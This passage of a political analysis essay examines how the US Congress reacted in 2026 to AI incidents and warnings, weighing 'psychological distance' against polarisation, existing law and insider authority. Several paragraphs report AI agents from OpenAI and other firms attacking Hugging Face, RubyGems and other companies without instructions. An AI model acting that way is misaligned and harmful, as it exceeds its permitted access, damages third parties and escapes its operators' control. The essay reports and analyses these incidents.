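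The Senate's priorities fit this reading. In September a bipartisan group introduced a bill to change federal permitting rules and protect households from the costs of supplying data centres with power. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it. Of the AI-related measures members had introduced since July, it was the only one to move quickly. It has not become law either, but none of the bills on catastrophic risk had come as far.

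By then a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and suspected Chinese espionage was also competing for attention. It led both parties to seek tighter limits on AI chip exports, which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. Congress may therefore respond to the events of 2026 with an AI law that has little to do with AI escaping control.

### Using the laws that already exist

Wimbish and Dayen, writing in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, think Congress was wrong to panic. They say mass panic is the worst setting for sound policy and ask why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws". They suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. They also see Amodei's suggestion that the largest companies coordinate their pace as a step towards a cartel.

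Trump reached a similar conclusion from the opposite side of politics, writing that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. His claim has some truth to it. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had to suspend the models for nearly three weeks, a more drastic effect than any American AI safety statute has had.

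But export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, and a president can impose or lift them with little explanation. They don't require a company to run particular tests or report the results. American criminal laws against hacking are aimed at people who break in deliberately, and it is unclear who fits that description when software breaks in without instructions. Hawley and a Democratic colleague have proposed a law that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents, presumably because they doubt current law is clear enough.

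Existing law is a reasonable way to punish a company for a known attack, but it is less useful for a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI's role had been public in the spring, Congress might have started its debate then. A duty to report incidents would have helped, and people can support one without believing that AI threatens human extinction.

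### Distance and its rivals

The first part of the prediction came true. Members of Congress paid far more attention to AI after the incidents and warnings, and made new proposals within days. The lack of a law by December is weak evidence against the claim about distance, because only twenty weeks had passed since Hugging Face's announcement and the House was away for six of them. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it took seventeen months to get a law, and the European Union's AI Act took much longer.

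The reasons opponents gave are stronger evidence. Trump called the danger a hoax, Vance suspected the companies' motives, Johnson feared losing to China and Barrasso had other bills to pass. None of them said that dangerous AI was too far off to worry about. Amodei had just said that a disaster could be six to twelve months away, a date that skeptics could easily have called absurd, but Trump attacked the warning itself rather than its timing.

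Psychological distance includes how unreal an event seems, so one could count a hoax as being as distant as anything can be. But Trump's public position did not change after several companies admitted that their models had hacked other firms or that they had been victims of such attacks. If events like those can't reduce the distance, the claim means little more than that people who don't believe in a danger won't act against it. Trump's comparison with climate change suggests polarisation instead, in which people judge a warning by who gives it.

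A rival explanation for the burst of activity is that people were responding to harm already done. A hack that has happened satisfies those who demand evidence, whatever they think about the future. The timing doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, though. The attack led to three bills in July but also met with considerable indifference, and the surge in Congress came seven weeks later, after a warning that reported no new damage. Congress's usual August recess explains some of the gap, but not why Coxon's resignation mattered so much.

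Insiders' authority may explain that better. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by the *Journal*, said it was the first time most politicians had heard from an actual AI researcher. That is an exaggeration, since Hinton and Bengio had been warning them since 2023, but Coxon had given up his job and could describe one of the leading companies from the inside. But Cruz, who had called the situation scary, joined David Sacks in questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

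The approaching election gave politicians another reason to talk about AI. Trump's posts created an opening for Democrats, and House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries took it the same day, calling the danger "very real". Voters' anger about data centres would have made AI an issue even without the attack. That anger doesn't explain why bills about rogue agents also attracted Republicans, though Republicans faced the same voters.

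Coxon's warning is also awkward for critics of the future-focused framing. He talked about everyone dying, the message that came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' contest, and it did more to get Congress's attention than months of reports about deepfakes and discrimination. A week later, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen joined safety organisations in a letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The signatories cited "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and also asked for child chatbot safeguards. The attack probably made the warning believable, and Coxon explained why the attack mattered. There is no way to check this without a similar attack that nobody interprets.

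The next Congress, which meets in January 2027, will have more members who want a law, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53. Trump can veto whatever they pass, and an override would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans even if every Democrat voted for it. Wiblin guesses that winning those votes would take another incident at least as shocking as the last, and advises people to draft the legislation now, while there is time to think. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that the AI policy window was "open, for now" and that his company intended to use it.
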